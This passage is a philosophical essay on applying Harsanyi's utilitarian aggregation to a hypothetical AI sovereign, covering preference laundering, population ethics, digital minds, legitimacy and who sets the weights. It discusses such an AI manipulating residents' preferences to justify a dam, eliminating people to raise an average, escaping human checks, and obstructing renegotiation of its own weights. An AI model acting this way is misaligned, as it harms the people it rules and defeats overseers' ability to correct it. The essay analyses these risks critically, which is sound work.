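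The person's own judgement remains the final standard. An addict who has weighed the facts and decided to quit has an informed preference for quitting, even if they keep giving in. Someone dying of cancer may just as reasonably prefer to stay on addictive painkillers. Freud, in the same position, refused strong painkillers because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a fashionable taste that someone has talked themselves into.

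To work out what someone would want if they knew more, Harsanyi suggested looking at their other preferences and at what knowledgeable people choose. The second method is risky for an AI that governs millions of people, because it can mistake an unusual taste for ignorance. Harsanyi also pointed out that observers can judge whether a person is well informed only by their own best information. For example, if an AI sovereign is wrong about how a dam would affect a valley, it will also be wrong about what the valley's residents would want if they understood those effects.

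In *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) objects that an observer who sorts true preferences from false ones can't avoid using their own standards. In his example, taken from the Bible, King Ahab offered Naboth a fair price for his vineyard, or better land elsewhere, and Naboth refused. An observer could say that Naboth's true preference was to sell. Heath thinks that Naboth had a right to refuse even if refusing was irrational. The valley's residents could claim the same right to keep their homes.

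Harsanyi would reply that knowing what is good for someone doesn't entitle us to force it on them. We may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but we may use force only if the drinking would do them intolerable damage or seriously harm bystanders. This limit is sensible, but it comes from outside the theorem. An AI that only maximised the sum of informed utilities would take the drink away whenever that raised the sum.

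More information doesn't always help, either. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams observe that someone living under a harsh regime may lack the courage to want freedom. They could know all the facts and still not want it.

### Malice, friendship and double counting

People also have preferences about one another. Suppose an AI could stage a public humiliation that would lower the victim's utility by 1 unit and raise each spectator's by 0.01. With more than 100 spectators, the humiliation would increase total utility. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill to one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even when they are a person's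 true preferences.

Leaving out envious preferences changes what the Pareto principle means. Suppose Ann and Bob are so envious that each cares twice as much about the other not having a banana as about having one. If both get bananas, each has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1, so both would prefer that neither got one. An AI that ignores envy would still hand out the bananas. It follows the Pareto principle for the remaining preferences, but its designers can no longer defend it by saying that it never overrides what everyone wants.

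Kind preferences cause a different problem. Suppose a treatment would give Carl 1 unit of utility or Nina 1.2. Carl has two friends who would each gain 0.5 from his recovery, while Nina has no friends. If the AI counts all preferences, treating Carl scores 2 and treating Nina scores 1.2, so it treats Carl. The benefit to Carl enters the sum once through him and again through each friend. This method would give lonely people less medical care than popular people who would benefit less from it.

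By 1992 Harsanyi wanted to exclude all "external" preferences from social utility, even friendly ones. External preferences are about other people's lives, or remote matters such as the number of stars in the galaxy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for a related exclusion. Suppose Carl is ill. If his friends lie awake worrying, their distress counts because it makes their own lives worse. But under Ng's exclusion, if they also want him to recover regardless of how it affects their own welfare, that wish should not count.

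Counting only what each person would gain for themselves removes the double counting, but it can override what a family agrees on. Suppose only one person can have a treatment, and a mother would gain 1 from it while her young son would gain 0.9. Both want the son to have it, but the AI would treat the mother. The designers have to choose between giving popular people an advantage and sometimes overruling people who agree because they love each other.

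### A book and two readers

Sen found a conflict between unanimity and personal freedom that doesn't depend on adding utilities. In his example, known as the liberal paradox, there is one copy of a book. Mr A doesn't want to read it, but he objects even more to Ms B reading it. She would enjoy the book, but she would like it even more if he had to read it. We can give them these utilities:

| Outcome | Mr A | Ms B | Sum |
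|---|---|---|---|
| A reads the book | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B reads the book | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose Mr A and Ms B may each decide whether they read the book. Mr A would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading is better than Mr A reading. Ms B would rather read it herself than have nobody read it, so Ms B reading is better than nobody reading. But both prefer Mr A reading to Ms B reading, so by the Pareto principle Mr A reading is better than Ms B reading. This makes the ranking circular, so no consistent ranking can respect both unanimity and even this small amount of personal choice for each of them.

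If each person decided for themselves whether to read the book, only Ms B would read it. An AI sovereign that gives both people's preferences positive weight can never prefer this outcome to Mr A reading the book, because both people rank it lower. With equal weights, the AI gives the book to Mr A, even though he doesn't want to read it.

In another chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist James Mirrlees proposes ignoring some external effects, such as Mr A's displeasure at what Ms B reads. If the AI counts only what each of them wants to do themselves, Ms B reading scores 2, nobody reading scores 1 and Mr A reading scores 0. The highest-scoring option lets each of them have their own way. But this protects their freedom only because neither person's choice affects anyone else's own life. If the AI were sure that forcing people to visit the dentist twice a year would make their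 own lives go better, forcing them would still give the higher total.

Harsanyi gave free choice a utility of its own, to explain why morality doesn't require people to spend every spare minute doing good. An AI could count this utility too. But if being free to skip the dentist were worth 0.1 units of utility, the AI would still force people to go whenever it expected the visit to be worth more than that. Sen and Williams suggest that rights may instead be valuable in themselves. In that case, we may have to reject the Pareto principle, since it depends only on preferences.

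### Preferences that the AI can change

An AI sovereign would also influence what people want, for example through schools, news and city planning. Suppose each valley resident counts enough for the AI to leave the valley alone. It then discovers that a year of well-made films about city life would leave most of them happy to go:

| Plan | Resident's utility by present preferences | Resident's utility by later preferences |
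|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley alone | 1 | 1 |
| Build the dam | 0 | 0 |
| Show the films, then build the dam | 0 | 0.9 |

If the AI uses the residents' present preferences, it has no reason to show the films. If it uses the preferences they will have when the dam is finished, it can flood the valley, supply the city with power and still report that nearly everyone is content. Harsanyi's definition of utility uses only a person's present preferences, which avoids the problem for a single decision. An AI that rules for fifty years must either keep acting on the preferences people had in its first year or update them, and updating gives it an incentive to make people easier to please.

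*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) calls this kind of influence a manipulation externality. An externality is usually a side effect that prices don't reflect, such as a factory's pollution of a river. We can measure the damage by asking the people downstream how much clean water is worth to them. If the factory could make them stop caring about the water, this measure would show no damage, because the preferences we use to judge welfare would have changed.

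Perrier doesn't count a change of preference as manipulation if it comes from a person's own learning or from public information. This distinction works well for a company that targets its customers. It is harder to apply to a sovereign that runs the schools and decides what the public hears, because the films about city life, for example, might contain nothing false.

### When choices decide who exists

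We have assumed so far that the AI knows whose utilities to add, but its policies also affect which people will be born, and how many. The Pareto principle gives little guidance on these choices, because someone who never exists has no preferences to consult. The AI therefore needs a way to compare populations of different sizes.

Suppose one policy leads to ten people with a utility of 5 each and another leads to twenty different people with 3 each. A total utilitarian chooses the second, by 60 to 50, and an average utilitarian chooses the first, by 5 to 3.

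The total also depends on where we set the zero of the utility scale. If we subtract 4 from everyone's utility, the totals become 10 and −20, and the total utilitarian switches to the smaller population. With a fixed population, this subtraction wouldn't change the ranking. A vNM utility function has an arbitrary zero, so choices among gambles can't determine where the zero should be. Someone has to set it by deciding which lives are good enough that adding them makes the world better.

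The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson call this threshold the critical level. Their rule subtracts it from each person's utility and then adds up the results:

| Critical level | Ten people at 5 | Twenty people at 3 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | Twenty people |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | Ten people |

*Uncertainty and critical-level population principles* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1998) extends the rule to risky prospects. In its simplest form, each possible person adds their chance of existing times the amount by which their expected utility, if they exist, exceeds the critical level. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ten more people will be born, and each would have a utility of 2 or 4 with equal probability, so an expected utility of 3. With a critical level of 1, they add 0.5 × 10 × (3 − 1) = 10. A more general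 version first transforms the utilities and the critical level, so it can give extra weight to the badly off. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) combines variable populations with the approach in which the AI has a ranking for every possible set of preferences.

A critical level of zero leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A thousand people with utilities of 0.06, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 60 and so count as better than ten people at 5, who have a total of 50. Raising the critical level to 1 prevents this, because the thousand people then score −940 and the ten score 40. But adding twenty people at 0.5, whose lives are worth living, then scores −10, while adding one person who suffers at −5 scores only −6. If the AI had to do one or the other, it would create the person who suffers.

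Maximising average utility has problems too. If nine people have utilities of 5 and one has 1, removing the worst-off person raises the average from 4.6 to 5. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers welfare functions that a very powerful AI might maximise after taking control. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI maximising the average at each moment would want to keep the population small, which "could mean anything from birth control policies to outright killing". Averaging the lifetime utilities of everyone who ever lives removes the reward for killing, because the victim stays in the average with a shorter life. It would still reward the AI for preventing the births of people who would be happy but slightly below average.

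Growiec and Prettner treat both views as extreme cases of a formula with a parameter *ν*, which determines how much population size matters. In a simplified version, the AI multiplies average utility by the number of people raised to the power *ν*, which gives the average if *ν* is 0 and the total if *ν* is 1. In the example, twenty people at 3 score higher only if *ν* is above about 0.74. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, because people disagree about such parameters, even an AI whose goals are aligned with human goals in principle could produce bad outcomes for many people.

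Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle which of these views is right. Harsanyi himself favoured the average, but some extensions of the theorem support the total. McCarthy and colleagues prove one for variable populations, under which the AI must maximise expected total utility if the ranking of individual prospects obeys the expected utility axioms. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* derives a family of total views without assuming that society obeys those axioms. Letting the population vary also removes the need for a contentious assumption in the fixed-population version of its theorem.

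The AI could also leave some populations unranked. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note in *Population ethics with thresholds* that most theories require every population to be comparable with every other. Suppose we aren't sure where the critical level lies between 0 and 2, and we call one population better only if it scores higher at every level in that range. Then a population of ten people at 5 and a population of twenty at 3 are unranked, since neither is better than the other, and the AI needs some other reason to choose between them.

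Designers could avoid all this by limiting the list to people alive today. Future generations would then matter only if present people care about them. But a wish for strangers to have good lives in 200 years is an external preference. If the designers also followed Harsanyi in excluding external preferences, the AI would have no reason to leave those strangers a habitable planet.

### Utility monsters and digital minds

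Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that utilitarianism seems to require us to give everything to "utility monsters", because they would gain more from it than others lose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that conscious software could make such beings real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency.

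Digital minds might become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They would be easy to copy because they are software. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain could experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains. Digital minds might also need far fewer resources. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical cases, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one.

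*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this list runs two different things together. One mind might outweigh a human by itself, or many ordinary minds might do so jointly. The difference matters for the choice of a common scale. Suppose an AI can send spare electricity either to a human's house or to a server. The server might run a single digital mind that would gain 1,000 times as much as the human, or 1,000 copies of a mind that would each gain the same amount as the human:

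| Rule | One mind that gains 1,000 times as much | 1,000 copies that each gain as much as the human |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being in a fixed common unit | Server wins, 1,000 to 1 | Server wins, 1,000 to 1 |
| Each utility scaled from 0 to 1 | Tie | Server wins, 1,000 to 1 |
| Equal variance | Tie | Server wins, 1,000 to 1 |
| Nash bargaining, with no electricity for anyone as the fallback | 50% chance for the human | 0.1% chance for the human |
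| 0–1 scaling, with copies sharing one person's weight | Tie | Tie |

The normalisations that give everyone an equal say stop the single monster, because they ignore how much it gains, but they don't stop the copies, because each copy counts as another person. Dividing one person's weight among the copies stops them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections, under which people who duplicate themselves must share their voting power with their duplicates. This rule seems much harder to accept for welfare. If all 1,000 copies were in agony, the AI would count each one's suffering as a thousandth of a human's.

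Shulman and Bostrom point out that equal say could also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. And it leaves out the feelings we ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something. They consider setting weights by bargaining power instead, which would stop super-beneficiaries from getting more than their power could secure. But this comes close to "might makes right", and it gives no guidance to those who want to help the weak.

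Minds with easily satisfied preferences raise a further difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. If the population is fixed, this mind has no influence, because nothing the AI does will change whether its preference is satisfied. But if the AI scales utilities over all possible alternatives and can create new minds, every new mind of this kind scores 1, the same as the best possible human life. An AI that maximised the total would then have reason to fill its computers with them. This scaling limits the influence of a utility monster, but it seems to give easily satisfied minds far too much weight.

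### Sharing resources with them

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third option is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

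An AI that adds well-being in a fixed common unit would still refuse the compromise if the last 0.01% of resources did more good for super-beneficiaries than for humans. Humans fare better if each individual's utility is scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.9 to each human and giving everything to super-beneficiaries is worth 0, while each super-beneficiary's utility is proportional to their share of resources. The compromise then gains each human 0.9 and loses each super-beneficiary 0.0001, so the AI prefers it as long as there are fewer than 9,000 super-beneficiaries for every human. With eight billion humans, the limit is 72 trillion super-beneficiaries, and a population that copies itself could eventually exceed that.

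Designers could avoid the problem by leaving digital minds off the list, which the theorem allows because it takes the list as given. But if nobody listed cared about a digital mind's suffering, Pareto indifference would require the AI to treat that suffering like the monument that nobody wanted. The same goes for animals. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. I find it hard to see how anyone who accepts this could leave out a conscious copy of a human mind. Designers who are unsure which AI systems are conscious would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

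### Changing the list

Once the list can change, both the AI and the people it serves have reasons to tamper with it:

| Rule | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Total utility | Creating as many minds as possible with utilities above zero |
| Average utility at each moment | Removing people who are worse off than average |
| Utility by people's later preferences | Making people want what they will get anyway |
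| Equal weight for each individual | Copying oneself, or creating many supporters |
| A fixed common unit | Redesigning oneself to gain more from resources |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that society could limit reproduction by requiring people who want to create digital minds to post a bond to cover the new minds' needs, or to obtain one of a limited number of permits. They argue that we would probably accept similar limits ourselves if humans could have a baby every few minutes. Such rules would reduce the incentives, but they restrict what the AI and its citizens may do to raise the sum, so the AI can't be guided by the sum alone.

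Another proposal is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so precisely to secure its consent, and compare this to genetically engineering children to have particular attitudes. Parents already try to pass on their values, but their children can reject them. An AI sovereign that could design its future citizens could ensure that they all approved of its rule, and under the Pareto principle their approval would then be a reason for whatever it did.

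## Would the right formula give an AI the right to rule?

Suppose the designers of an AI sovereign have settled the common scale and the weights, and the AI has correctly calculated that building the dam scores higher than leaving the valley alone. The valley's residents accept the arithmetic but refuse to leave. To justify forcing them out, the AI needs the further premise that an AI with the right ranking may act on it over people's objections.

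Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply this premise. It connects the AI to the people through the Pareto principle, which applies only when nobody objects, so it doesn't cover the disputes in which authority matters. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi held that the only instructions rational argument can prove are conditional ones, such as what to do *if* you want an impartial and sympathetic observer to approve. Such an instruction can guide an AI whose designers want it to be impartial, but it doesn't oblige the residents to leave.

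### Following rules instead of the sum

Philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness, which determines which actions are right, from a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. A surgeon's standard may be the patient's health, but she still follows a checklist because reasoning from scratch would lead to more mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the distinction to training in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If developers ask a cross-section of people which answers are harmful, the majority may overlook insults that only a minority recognises. A developer who cares about everyone equally might therefore do better to give the minority's judgements extra weight.

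Harsanyi went further and made rules part of the standard of rightness. *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (Harsanyi 1985) defines act utilitarianism as the view that the right action is the one with the highest expected social utility in the situation at hand. Under rule utilitarianism, which he favoured, the right action follows the correct moral rule, meaning the one that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations.

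Harsanyi illustrated the difference between act and rule utilitarianism with a vote. A thousand people support an important measure, 800 will vote against it, and voting is a slight nuisance. An act utilitarian supporter votes only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because her vote would then decide the result. Exactly 800 is very unlikely, so most supporters stay home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians must all follow the same rule, so they compare everybody voting with nobody voting, and they all vote.

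A single AI has less need to coordinate with others, but Harsanyi thought rules were useful mainly because they shape expectations and incentives. If people may break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good, nobody can rely on promises, and few will work now for a reward later. The same applies to property under an AI sovereign. Suppose a farmer would lose 6 units of utility by planting an orchard and gain 10 from the fruit. There is a 50% chance that, by harvest time, someone else would gain 11 from it.

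| AI's policy | Farmer's expected gain from planting | Does she plant? | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fruit to whoever would gain most | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | No | 0 |
| Always let the farmer keep it | 10 − 6 = 4 | Yes | 4 |

The first policy would produce 4.5 if the farmer planted anyway, but she can see what would happen and doesn't plant. To get the total of 4, the AI has to leave the fruit alone even when moving it would add 1 to the sum. Harsanyi concluded that rights of this kind should give way to immediate gains only in very rare cases.

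The philosopher R. M. Hare defended rules on other grounds. His *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* argues that people can't reliably tell, when they have to choose, which action will turn out best, so they should usually follow firm general principles. But he allowed that the closer someone comes to being an archangel, the more safely they can depart from those principles in unusual cases. A very capable AI might seem close enough to do so. Harsanyi's argument doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable, because the farmer's decision depends on what she expects the AI to do with her fruit.

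Harsanyi also assumed that everyone would know the rules, partly because anyone could in principle calculate the best ones. Citizens couldn't repeat the calculations of an AI that far surpassed them, so it would have to publish its rules and keep them stable. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that rules AI agents adapt in real time will lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and will amount to arbitrary power. If an AI recalculated the best property law every hour, the farmer would again be unable to rely on her property rights.

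Rule utilitarianism would make an AI sovereign a better ruler, but the AI would still write the rules and the exceptions. If a rule that lets it clear valleys for large dams produces the highest expected total utility, the residents would have to leave. Their rights would limit what the AI may do in individual cases, but they would have no say over which rights they have.

### Can good results justify authority?

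A utilitarian would answer the residents by pointing to results. People don't usually ask what entitles a fire brigade to break down a door. If an AI would prevent thousands of deaths a year that an elected government would not, the government's defenders must explain why its procedures are worth that many lives. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this the strongest case for government by AI but argues against it.

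A more careful version of the defence draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. Most people couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, for example, but they can see whether prices are stable.

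On this defence, the AI has authority only as long as it produces better results than the alternative would, and those results include how people feel about being governed by it. If everyone preferred an elected government with somewhat worse policies, the Pareto principle would require the AI to prefer stepping down. If a few people wanted it to stay, it would have to weigh their preferences against everyone else's.

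Proceduralists reply that it matters who makes a decision and how, apart from the results. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than others makes someone their boss. Rost illustrates this with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but didn't let them base a sentence on its prediction alone. Even if COMPAS had predicted better than the judges, its accuracy wouldn't have given it the right to decide who goes to prison.

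Steingrüber and Baum (2025), by contrast, argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if we knew for certain what an AI ought to do, we could justify its authority by appealing to that knowledge. In practice, reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. This leaves a "justificatory gap", which advocates of democracy try to fill by giving everyone affected a say. On this view, settling the premises and weights would largely justify the AI's authority, while on Estlund's it would not. The dam case favours Estlund. Many states can force people to sell their homes for public works, but the owners can usually challenge the decision in court and vote against the government that made it. The valley's residents could do neither, and agreeing with the AI's arithmetic wouldn't make up for that.

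Defenders of democracy can't rely on accuracy alone. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of finding it. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another and may be wrong more often than right, and that the same theorem could be used to defend a panel of experts. An AI that knew how everyone had voted could also do at least as well as the majority by copying its answer.

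A better argument for voting is that people can see how it works. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that an AI's reading of what the public wants should not replace elections, because the rules for combining people's views must be evident to everybody. The valley's residents couldn't check a sum of utilities the way a losing party can check an election result by asking for a recount. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even correct decisions look arbitrary if a system can't give reasons that people understand.

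The most serious objection to the AI's authority, even for a utilitarian, is that people might be unable to check its results. Rost argues that anyone who judges a ruler by results needs an independent way to check them. Legislators can compare inflation with the central bank's target, question its officials and replace its leaders. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, it might be the only one able to tell whether the measures of its success still tracked what people valued. This problem is especially bad for an AI that maximises Harsanyi's sum, because nobody publishes a figure for total utility. The designers would choose the scale and weights, and the AI would estimate people's utilities. Citizens would notice a famine, but they couldn't tell from food supplies or life expectancy whether the AI had correctly weighed the valley's interests against the city's.

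Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A perfectly kind sovereign would still dominate its citizens in this sense. Rost's paper also considers an AI confined to a few tasks and subject to human override and periodic renewal. Even then, people may be unable to use the override in practice, because the AI would outmatch them. Ancient Rome gave its dictators six months to deal with an emergency, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But other Romans could hold a dictator to the limit, whereas an AI sovereign would have no equals who could do so.

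A utilitarian could complain that Rost takes these tests from democratic theory and so assumes what is in dispute. That complaint is fair against Pettit's idea of freedom, but not against the worry about checking results. Good results could justify giving an AI limited powers that people can take back, but they are a poor reason to give it irrevocable ones, because people would have no remedy if the results got worse.

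### Would greater ability help?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise four objections to an AI that aims to satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences. The first is that people's gains and losses may not be comparable. They accept some comparisons. For example, if one person avoids a little inconvenience by refusing to wear a mask and makes someone else severely ill, they think the illness should count for more. But they argue that comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't provide. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, because even perfect predictions of Ann's and Bob's choices wouldn't establish how to weigh her utility against his.

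Their second objection is that planning for everyone is too hard to compute. Some problems of planning under uncertainty have no general method of solution, and for others the time that known methods take can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Markets and other decentralised arrangements can sometimes need exponentially less computation. A very capable AI would face the same mathematical limits, but it would only need a plan that was better than the alternatives, not the best possible one. If a market would set the price of bread better than the AI could, a utilitarian AI would leave it to the market. So the objection is a reason not to make decisions by central planning, but it gives little reason to reject total utility as the standard for judging them.

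The third objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI would have an incentive to do it, because AI companies need investors and must obey their governments. A more capable AI would make this problem worse, since controlling it would be worth more. Yet the same incentives can undermine negotiation, because a company or country that expects to win the race has little reason to bargain with those it expects to beat.

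Finally, they warn that trying to build such a system would concentrate enormous power and probably lead to a "tyranny of creator values". This danger grows with the system's abilities. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence quickly went on to superintelligence. The project might be able to disarm every military rival and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make its governing board a world government in practice. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a similar risk in law enforcement, where the people who control the AI agents would gain unprecedented legal power. This objection applies equally to any AI sovereign, whatever moral theory it follows.

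### Do negotiated norms avoid trade-offs?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems instead of one that serves humanity's total preferences. Each would follow norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. Self-driving cars would obey the rules of the road, and personal assistants would help their users without harming others. This approach, which they call contractualist, doesn't require anyone to be impartially benevolent, because people with different aims can all gain from keeping the agreement. The public can also debate a short list of norms more easily than a formula with eight billion terms.

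Negotiated norms still trade one person's interests against another's. Suppose a lower speed limit would take a million hours of travellers' time for each life it saved, while extra hospital safety checks would take four million hours of patients' time for each life. Drivers' groups defeat the speed limit, and patients' groups win the hospital checks. Nobody has stated what a life is worth, but the two decisions imply that it is worth less than a million hours on the road and at least four million in hospital.

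The mismatch is wasteful because the speed limit would save four lives instead of one for the same four million hours. If everyone shared the hours and the risks equally, everyone, before knowing whose lives were at stake, would prefer to swap the two policies. Negotiating norms separately can therefore violate the Pareto principle. The negotiators could avoid this by settling the two questions together at a single rate, but they would be doing explicitly what Harsanyi's formula requires.

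Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think bargaining from self-interest is enough. They want norms that the AI's makers can justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. But to decide whether the valley's residents can reasonably reject the dam, someone still has to compare their losing a home with other people paying a larger electricity bill. This comparison between people may be easier than putting every possible outcome on one scale, because it covers only the interests at stake in that decision.

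Real negotiations also favour those with more to offer or less to lose, and they leave out people who haven't been born. Where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow norms people would agree to. Predicting an agreement saves time, but an AI that then enforces its prediction has much the same power over the valley as one that calculates a sum. An actual agreement is valuable because the residents can refuse to sign it or ask to reopen it, and a predicted agreement gives them neither option.

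### Whoever sets the weights

We have supposed so far that the weights were settled. In reality someone would have to choose them, and the choice can decide almost everything. Suppose an AI divides £100 million between three regions, and each region's utility is the square root of the money it receives. The AI maximises the weighted sum of the three utilities:

| Weights (north : centre : south) | North | Centre | South |
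|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | £33m | £33m | £33m |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | £82m | £9m | £9m |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | £9m | £82m | £9m |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | £98m | £1m | £1m |

A region's share rises with the square of its weight, so the north needs only three times the others' weight to get four fifths of the budget. All four divisions are Pareto-optimal, because the AI spends everything and no region can gain unless another loses. An inspector who checked only whether the AI obeyed Harsanyi's conditions would approve all four. Whoever sets the weights could favour the north heavily and still truthfully say that the AI never passes up a change that would benefit someone and harm nobody.

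Developers already make choices of this kind, often without describing them as weights. Hall and colleagues observe that engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources increasingly have to decide what society wants, and that they mostly follow industry conventions. Deciding whom to ask also assigns weights. Conitzer and colleagues report that AI developers have used online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to recruit people to judge their models' answers. People the developers don't recruit have no direct weight in the resulting data, although the recruits may share some of their preferences.

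An article in Lawfare (2026) makes a related complaint about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model, Claude. It argues that the company's presentation makes the document look more legitimate than it is and plays down where the power to shape the AI's behaviour lies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide questions such as the use of AI to identify bombing targets, and that the answers shouldn't depend on the moral courage of one chief executive. Similarly, publishing the weights that an AI sovereign gives each region would let the south see that it counts for a third as much as the north, but wouldn't by itself give the south the power to change this.

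Letting governments choose the weights would move the dispute to how many votes each government gets. Forethought argues that if the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become a world government, there is more reason to have a coalition of democratic countries run it, though it doesn't claim this would be best all things considered. It points out that with one vote per country, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could take control by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital population. Forethought therefore sees more reason for fixed votes that roughly reflect each country's size at the start. It concedes that these could become very unequal. If one of two equal countries grew tenfold, each of its people would end up with a tenth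 of the voting power of someone in the other. Countries outside the coalition would get benefits and assurances, but authoritarian governments among them would get little formal power.

Forethought also sees a case for making the arrangement temporary and renegotiating it after a set number of years, as the founding members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. This would be difficult with an AI that maximises a fixed weighted sum. Suppose the south wins equal weight at the next talks, so that the budget would be split equally. An equal split scores about 29 under the AI's present weights of 3 : 1 : 1, while the current division scores about 33, so the AI has a reason to obstruct the change. The designers would have to make the AI willing to accept new weights even when the result is worse by its present ones.
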